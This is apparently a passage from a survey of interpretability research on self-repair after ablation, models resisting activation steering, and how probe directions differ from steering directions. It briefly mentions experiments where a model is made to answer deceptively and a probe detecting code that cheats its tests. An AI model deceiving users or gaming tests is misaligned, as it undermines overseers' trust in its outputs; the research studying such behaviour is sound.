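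Finding the right group is also difficult. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, and far more sets of nine, so researchers need a way to choose candidates. A null result from ablating a group is stronger evidence than one from ablating a single latent, but any latent left out of the group can still act as a backup.

When ablating a group of features removes a behaviour, restoring them one at a time can show how they combine to produce it. For two features with activations a and b, if the output is min(1, a + b), restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the output is a × b, both must be restored. If later layers don't use a, only restoring b has an effect.

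## How later parts of a model offset an intervention

Self-repair depends on later components changing their outputs after an edit, unlike redundancy, where parallel copies are active from the start. Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from experiments on attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which reads from its own selection of earlier tokens and adds its own vector to the residual stream.

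### Direct and total effects

Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and the margin is the correct name's logit minus the other's. The final residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can work out how much each component adds to the margin. If one head adds 3.0, that is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the margin when the experimenter removes the head and lets the rest of the model run. If the margin falls by only 2.2, later components have returned 0.8. This difference is the self-repair:

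self-repair = change in margin − change in the head's direct effect = −2.2 − (−3.0) = 0.8.

The 0.8 could come from a later head that used to add nothing and now adds 0.8. It could also come from a later neuron that used to subtract 0.8 in response to the first head's output, and no longer does. We can't distinguish these cases with a single ablation if we measure only the final margin.

The comparison works only for components that affect the answer directly. In the language model studied in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mainly supply information to later layers. For a feature that acts this way, the gap between total and direct effects doesn't measure self-repair.

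### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered the phenomenon while studying how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of test sentences, with an average margin of 3.56. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the researchers called name movers, read from the right name and copy it to the output.

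Removing all three heads at once reduced the margin by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them already resembled the name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

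McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to tolerate damage, and Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused self-repair. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

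The researchers expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since removal also deprives later layers of information. For most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing.

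The attention and MLP responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more after ablations in earlier layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had also found two heads that lowered the correct name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) helped explain why a model would contain such heads by studying one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text.

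Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. The head is useful in general but counterproductive when the right answer is a name that has already appeared.

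This suppression also produces self-repair. When an experimenter ablates the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before this head, so the head suppresses it less. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the ablation.

Backup heads instead raise the logit of whichever name they read from, but they read less from a name that the name movers are already copying. Removing the name movers makes the backup heads read more from the correct name. After this ablation, the suppressing heads subtract less and the backup heads add more, so both effects that could explain the 0.8 in the opening example occur in the same model on the same task.

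### Self-repair in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair beyond narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads in several model families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later changes overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads, including at least one with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

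One is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and the model scales up everything that remains. The change in a logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

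Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the effect, even though no later head or neuron has responded.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean-ablation and 100% with zero-ablation. Across many layers and models, rescaling restored an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. They limited each share to between 0% and 100% before averaging because individual shares were so erratic, and counting negative shares as zero can inflate the average.

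The other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, works like the neuron that stops subtracting 0.8. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds to a logit, and they cancel less when the head is missing. A few neurons often had large effects. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most responsive neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

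However, the neurons responsible for self-repair changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Disabling a fixed set of neurons would therefore not prevent most of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also tentatively suggest that models behave this way because the residual stream serves as a provisional answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If one head doesn't copy a name, the task is still unfinished when a later head reads the stream. In support of this, backup heads began copying names when the experimenters gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But later components did not seem to compensate for heads that perform basic operations, such as finding the previous token, so this explanation can't cover every component.

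### The dose of an ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that later units already depend on a component's signal in the unmodified model, often by counteracting it. On this account, ablating the component sets the signal to a different value and the later units respond as they always would, so nothing switches on. Earlier studies could not distinguish a steady dependence from a switch because they compared only two states, intact and ablated.

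To get intermediate states, Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of factual statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons in the middle or later layers accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the total margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53–57%.

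The dose, λ, measures how much of its natural signal a core neuron carries. It is 1 when the neuron has its natural activation, −1 when it has the activation from the partner statement, and 0 halfway between them. If an experimenter sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the average of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the natural one.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint m is then 4 and the difference Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the distinction between true and false. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is further towards "false" than the neuron's activation on the false statement. Zero-ablation can therefore add the opposite signal instead of removing the original one.

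Mean-ablation usually gives a dose near 0 on average if the data are balanced, but individual doses can be far from 0. When Ahmad and colleagues applied it to two name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the core was at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's margin fell. A positive contribution, E, supports the right verdict and a negative one works against it. They propose that

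E(λ) = own + γλ,

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal and γ is the strength of the dependence.

For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, for example, own is −0.404 and γ is −0.399 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of about −0.80 in the unmodified model, −0.40 when the core is neutral, and almost zero when the core's signal is reversed. The measured contributions were −0.77 in the unmodified model and +0.02 with the signal reversed.

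In ordinary operation, this neuron lowers the right verdict's margin by about 0.8, and roughly half of that is a response to the core. Neutralising the core removes that half, so the neuron lowers the margin by about 0.4 less. A researcher who saw only the ablation might conclude that the neuron had started to raise the margin, when it was still lowering it by a smaller amount. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

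When the core's signal is reversed, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a counterweight, a unit that works against the core, pushes towards the right one. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −1.42 to +0.47 as the dose went from 1 to −1.

Normalisation can't cause such a change of sign, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. For a prominent counterweight in each of three models, this rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. This is consistent with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because they replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Giving a neuron the opposite signal need not shorten it.

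### How far the evidence supports the dose law

Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 later units follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a unit if its slope differed reliably from zero, so a unit could qualify even if its response wasn't a straight line.

In a separate test of the response's shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model. However, joining the neighbouring measured points cut the squared error, scaled by measurement precision, to about a quarter of the lines' error, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear within the natural range, but slightly curved. Beyond a dose of −1, it usually levels off.

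A smooth response is evidence against a sudden switch, but the measurements are averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be smooth.

The negative contributions in the unmodified models are better evidence that units already work against the core. But a negative γ does not guarantee a negative contribution. Suppose own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4. The unit contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.4 at a dose of 0, so it behaves like a backup whose contribution grows gradually as the dose falls, yet it counts as a counterweight. Two of the counterweights in Mistral-7B support the right verdict even in the unmodified model, with fitted contributions of about +0.2.

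In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signals of two name movers and examined the ten heads in later layers that belong to the published circuit. Seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Five of the other six were backup name movers.

The second suppressing head at first seemed to be an exception, because its response fell and then rose. But much of the name movers' influence reached it through the first suppressing head. Once the experimenters controlled that head as well, a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%, and the slope almost quadrupled.

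Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of an existing dependence. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' findings on the suppressing heads. For the backup heads, "release" is reasonable but "counterweight" is misleading, because McDougall and colleagues found that these heads do not have large negative contributions before the ablation. The name movers' output keeps the backup heads from copying the name. Removing that output lets them copy it, which adds a contribution that was absent before but doesn't require any part of the model to detect damage.

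The main experiments cover one kind of task and one answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also used the models' weights to choose units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence of how common counterweights are among other units.

The weights also partly predicted which units would respond. A unit's slope tended to be steeper when its input directions better matched the core's output direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Before making an edit, a researcher could use this measure to find components likely to offset it, although the measure predicts the size of the slope and not its sign.

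### What counterweights mean for correlation

According to a footnote, Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. Intervening on these neurons then changed the verdict a great deal, so correlation did help find features that matter in this case. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many other neurons separated the statements well but had little effect, so the paper gives no success rate for this method.

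Counterweights make the same method risky. A unit's contribution is measured by swapping its activation between a true statement and its false partner, so any unit with a non-zero contribution must respond differently to the two. Counterweights therefore also track truth, at least on some pairs. Ablating a counterweight could strengthen the right verdict, and amplifying its response could weaken that verdict. This may also have happened in the Turkish example, where a feature chosen for its association with the model's confidence was lowering the right answer's probability, though Guo and colleagues did not test for it.

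### From heads and neurons to features

McGrath and colleagues left open whether a Hydra effect exists for features. Ahmad and colleagues partly answer this because they studied single neurons and directions, but they did not study SAE latents.

Ablating a latent probably triggers self-repair, because later layers receive only the residual stream and so respond the same way to a missing latent as to a missing head that wrote the same vector. How much they compensate should depend on which part of the vector they respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the correct name's logit from the signal that passes from the name movers to later heads. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output. Ablating a latent that represents only the name's output direction might therefore weaken the suppressing heads' response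 without activating the backup heads.

For a feature that acts directly on the output, a researcher can check for self-repair by running the ablation twice, once with all later components frozen at their original outputs and once with them free to change. If the effect is large in the frozen run and small in the free run, later components have offset much of it. If the effect is small in both runs, self-repair is not the reason. Freezing the normalisation factor separately shows how much of the offset comes from rescaling.

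Self-repair explains weak effects better than absent ones. Even the 70% restored in the Chinchilla model leaves 30% of the effect to measure. Repair can be almost complete on a narrow task, as in the name-mover experiment, but the results on ordinary text suggest that this isn't typical.

### When steering meets resistance

Steering often adds to a signal instead of removing it, which would increase the amount a counterweight offsets. If the line for the Mistral neuron continued to a dose of 2, the neuron's contribution would go from −0.80 to −1.20, cancelling 0.40 of what the stronger core signal added. This is only an illustration, because Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses above 1.

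Rushing and Nanda tested this more directly by scaling a head's output and adding it back to the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the right token, and the reduction grew in proportion to the amount added. Other heads contributed more. A model can therefore dampen or amplify an added signal, depending on which component reads it.

A steering vector can also lose influence without any such response. Each layer normalises its input, so the vector's effect depends on its length relative to that of the whole residual stream. A vector of length 10 is 10% as long as a stream of length 100. If later layers triple the stream's length without adding to the vector, the ratio falls to about 3%.

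Ali and co-workers reported in 2025 that one common steering method became less effective in larger models, which seemed to "drown out" the edit. Later layers may have been counteracting it, but the steering vector could also have been small compared with the larger models' activations, and we can't tell which from the weaker change in behaviour alone.

### Models that correct themselves mid-answer

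A model can also compensate over the course of an answer, because the text it has already written is part of its input. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered 38 requests for explanations. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a latent for body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

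The experimenters set the steering strength for each latent so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided the answers into attempts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, the five models never started again in 7,892 answers.

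Off-topic text alone can prompt a model to restart its answer, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Continued steering reduced these figures to 2–3% and about 50%.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when no relevant text came before them and 30.4 when they followed a relevant passage of matched length. Text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that recent relevant text explains only about half of the improvement. The comparison probably overstates the other half, because they studied only episodes in which the correction had succeeded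 and did not select the other continuations for success.

They also found 26 latents that responded differently to relevant answers than to answers paired with the wrong question. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random latents with similar activity raised it slightly, to 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, the targeted ablation cut the rate by 30–45%. Here too, the latents found by association had a real effect, but most of the self-correction remained after they were removed.

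Explicit self-correction is too rare to explain why steering often fails. The count leaves out answers that return to the question without saying so, but it also comes from conditions that favour correction, where the steering was strong enough to derail an answer and pushed it toward a plainly irrelevant topic. Instructions can make self-correction much more common. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting, the rate of successful self-correction rose to 14.8%.

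## Whether the direction that best reads a concept also best changes it

Researchers can use a probe to find a direction that reads a concept, then steer along that direction to try to change the concept. Steering this way had no effect in the two-neuron network with cancelling noise. Whether it works in a language model depends on how closely the best direction for reading the concept matches the best direction for changing it.

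### The case for a single direction

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people have used the phrase for three different claims. The first is that the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", are parallel. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a vector changes a concept without changing others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly calls it a family of hypotheses.

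Park and colleagues proved that the three claims fit together at the last step of a language model. That step gives each word y a probability proportional to exp(h · u_y), where h is the final vector for the text so far and u_y is a fixed vector for the word. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are h · (u_queen − u_king), so the difference between the two word vectors is a probe for gender. If the differences for other male and female word pairs are parallel to this one, a single vector r reads gender for all of them.

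Adding r to h raises the gender reading but may also change other readings. Suppose r is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French versus English. Adding (1, 0) raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged, so it is the better steering vector for gender.

The steering vector s can be computed from the reading vector:

s = C⁻¹r,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. If words in the example vary equally and independently in gender and language, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the formula gives s = (1, −1). It comes from what Park and colleagues call the causal inner product,

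⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

which replaces the usual dot product as the measure of whether two reading vectors are perpendicular. It is designed to equal zero for concepts that can vary independently, as it does for (1, 0) and (1, 1). After a change of coordinates based on C, the reading and steering vectors become the same vector.

The theory therefore supports a single direction per concept only in the new coordinates. It predicts two vectors per concept in the ordinary coordinates that researchers steer in. It also assumes that knowing one concept for a random word gives little information about the other. Many formulas satisfy the theory's requirements, and Park and colleagues took the simplest because they had no principle for choosing among them.

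They tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. Word differences were aligned for 26 of 27 concepts, all but thing-to-part. After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. It did not change the choice between "king" and "King", as the theory predicts. Their finding that independent concepts are nearly perpendicular is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports the same pattern where it should not occur. The theory covers only the model's last step, whereas researchers usually steer in the middle layers.

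### Why the mean difference might be safer

By the time of these proofs, experiments had begun to suggest that the mean difference can steer a model better than a trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker cite two studies of truthfulness, by Li and co-workers (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024).

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which it credits to Nora Belrose. Suppose later layers read a concept from the activation h as w · h, where w is unknown. We assume only that the reading is higher on average for examples with the concept, so w · Δμ is positive, where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. Steering along Δμ then always raises the reading, while steering in any other direction would lower it for some w that fits the assumption.

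The argument guarantees only the sign of the effect, which could be tiny. Moving activations along the mean difference has no effect if later layers don't use the dimensions where the two classes differ, as in the two-neuron network. Another direction may also work better for a particular w.

### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Comparing two fixed directions can't show whether something between them would work better. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions,

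w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with within-class variance e, the formula divides the mean difference by e + λ. A small λ suppresses noisy directions, which helps a probe, while a very large λ treats all directions alike and returns the mean difference.

They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. If a quiet direction has a variance of 0.01τ and a noisy one has a variance of 100τ, then at λ = τ the formula keeps about 100 times as much of the mean difference along the quiet direction as along the noisy one. At λ = 100τ, it keeps only about twice as much.

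Sadeghi and Becker edited Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B a little before the middle layer. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

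A direction can look effective simply because it disturbs the model more. All directions were therefore compared at the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The permitted change was only 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Edits with the same small effect on unrelated text could still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

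In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

To check other depths, they repeated the comparison at ten layers per model with a coarser set of six directions. At each layer, they identified one set of directions within one standard error of the best for probing, and another for steering. The steering set was closer than the probing set to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 combinations amount to far fewer independent tests, because they include neighbouring layers of the same three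 models, but the pattern is very consistent.

Most of it can be explained by assuming that only the part of an edit along the mean difference, Δμ, affects the answer. At λ = τ, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the side-effect limit allows an edit along it to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ. Its effect should then be about a third to two thirds as large. Across the family, this calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, though it often got the size of the effect wrong.

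### The uncertain best point for steering

It is less clear whether a direction between the two ends steers better than the mean difference. In the original sentiment experiments, the best intermediate direction was 27–56% more effective on new data. For truthfulness, the largest gain was just under 10%.

The original experiments used different texts for probing and steering. For sentiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiments with matched texts. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. They chose the intermediate direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other.

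| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best intermediate, original texts | Best intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
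| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the gain for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The ratio for truthfulness in Gemma was large mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect, not because the intermediate direction improved. The gain also varied with the layer and the steering method. In Qwen and Llama, an intermediate direction steered truthfulness 40–73% better than the mean difference when activations were rotated towards the direction instead of having it added to them. However, with intermediate directions, rotation edited task text more strongly than neutral text, which favoured those directions.

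In all six matched comparisons, the best directions for probing and for steering were in different parts of the family of directions. A researcher who has only a probe can therefore expect to find a better steering direction closer to the mean difference, but has to test to find the best one.

The gap may be smaller for other concepts. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "unknown", a direction based on whether any of a model's sampled answers to a trivia question was correct. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering with the probe's direction turned 28% into abstentions in Qwen and 18% in Gemma, compared with 30% and 18% for the mean difference. In Llama, the probe's direction turned 32% into abstentions and the mean difference turned 44%.

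A probe's direction can also be good enough for steering without being the best one. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that steering InternVL2-1B, a small model that handles images and text, along a probe for the number of objects in a picture improved its counting. Random directions only made counting worse, as did the probe's direction beyond a certain strength.

### Directions that steer but hardly read

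Gemma's mean-difference direction was little better than chance at detecting truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) or sentiment (0.631). But steering along it raised the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, almost as much as the 0.60 nats in Qwen.

For example, suppose two numbers are both higher by 1 when the concept is present, but the second also has noise with a standard deviation of 10. The mean difference is (1, 1). Used as a probe, it adds the two numbers, and the noise lowers its AUROC to about 0.56. If later layers use only the first number, steering along (1, 1) still raises that number by 1. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference does contain a large component that helps neither to read the concept nor to steer it.

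A probe score is therefore a poor basis for choosing or rejecting a steering direction, or for choosing a layer. In layer 14 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960, and steering with the mean difference raised the margin by 0.333 nats. In layer 28, the best probe still scored 0.937, but steering with the mean difference raised the margin by only 0.011 nats, even though the experimenters allowed almost five times the side effect. The model may already have used the information by that depth.

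### Moving directions between models

Reading and steering vectors also behave differently when researchers move them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M that predicts model B's activations from model A's on neutral text, and a separate reverse map. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so M converts it directly. A probe scores activations, so using A's probe in B requires converting B's activations to A's and scoring them there, which is the same as multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map.

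How well a direction transfers between models depends on using the right rule. When the experimenters moved Gemma's mean differences into Llama and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, the transferred directions had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. With the rule for probes, they had between −13% and 7%. Probes failed similarly when the experimenters moved them into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors.

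With the right rule for each, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC cannot exceed 1, which makes losses near the top look small. On a scale without that limit, the probes did better in only nine. By criteria set in advance, nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text, which may have caused some of the loss in steering effect.

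### Probes that rely on quiet directions

Probes with little or no regularisation can put most of their weight on directions that barely vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this with ridge regression, which predicts a number from activations and penalises large weights. Along each principal component, a direction of variation uncorrelated with the others, the weight is

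weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + λ/n),

where λ is now the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a tiny covariance produces a large weight if the variance is tinier still.

For example, suppose a useful direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.8 with the target, while a quiet one has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could be chance. Their weights are 0.45 and 10. The large weight has little effect on the prediction, because it multiplies a number that hardly changes. But steering adds the weights themselves to the activation, so nearly all the edit goes into the quiet direction. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.44 and 0.01.

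Ridge regression on a two-class label produces the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the inputs' covariance with the label, and so to the difference between the two class means.

Emneby and colleagues first studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. For this process, one can calculate exactly how probable each hidden state is and what the model should therefore predict. They then asked Llama-2-7B for the birth decades of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction in Llama, they copied the activation's value along it from one person's prompt to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

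They also used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction purely for its intervention effect. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| Direction | Small transformer: reading error | Small transformer: intervention error | Llama-2-7B: reading error | Llama-2-7B: intervention error |
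|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probes without a penalty had the lowest reading errors but almost no effect when used for intervention. In Llama-2, intervening with them left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe was 26 degrees from the DAS direction, compared with 85 degrees for the probe without a penalty. Even the best directions only halved the error in Llama-2.

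Testing the probes on new examples would have exposed the problem in Llama-2, where the unpenalised probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer. There, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the penalised one on new data, yet it had no effect on the output.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its intervention effect, because too strong a penalty also made steering worse. They chose and evaluated the penalty on the same data, but they compared about a dozen candidates, so this probably inflated the result only slightly.

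### A truth probe taken apart

A probe's direction can affect behaviour even if most of the features that resemble it do not. In the experiment where Gemma-2-9B answered factual statements deceptively, Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into SAE latents. If latent i has value z_i and decoder direction d_i, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ z_i (w · d_i).

Of the 100 latents most aligned with the probe (those with the largest |w · d_i|), only 12 were also among the 100 with the largest average gradient of the True/False margin, though this is still about 20 times the number expected by chance.

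Ablating latents chosen by alignment alone flipped few answers. To find out why, Tiwari and colleagues also chose latents by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, a measure that depends on both alignment and activation. The table compares results for sets of 16 latents, averaged over five samples of statements.

| How the latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
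|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most effective set was chosen without using the model's output. Only three of its latents were among the 16 most aligned with the probe, so much of the failure came from ignoring activation. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the probe's reading, even if it is perfectly aligned, so ablating it removes nothing. The gradient ranking also ignored activation. Guo and colleagues avoid this flaw with an attribution score that multiplies the gradient by the size of the edit.

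Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than the 16 best latents did. So the direction does affect the output, and the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, describes the alignment ranking better than it describes the probe. Unlike most probes, this one comes from a regression that predicts activations from labels rather than labels from activations, which makes it more like a mean difference.

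The effect was narrow, though. Ablating the shared latents, which ranked high on both alignment and gradient, changed answers almost only from True to False and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. In a sample balanced across 12 kinds of statement, 24% of answers about Spanish–English translation flipped, but none flipped for two other kinds of statement. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. The latents seem to contribute evidence for "True", so removing them biases the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

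Tiwari and colleagues also tried a logistic-regression probe but rejected it because its most important features depended on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the top 30 features found without a penalty were still in the top 30 at the strongest penalty. For another probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, the SAE reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating latents could hardly change that probe's reading of the original activations, so it would have been a weak test of whether the model uses the signal.

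### Directions that change the output through an unused route

A direction can both read a concept and change the output without being the route that the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units to demonstrate this. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

2 × (second unit) + (third unit) = x.

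The third unit carries the signal from x to the output. The first unit also tracks x but isn't connected to the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

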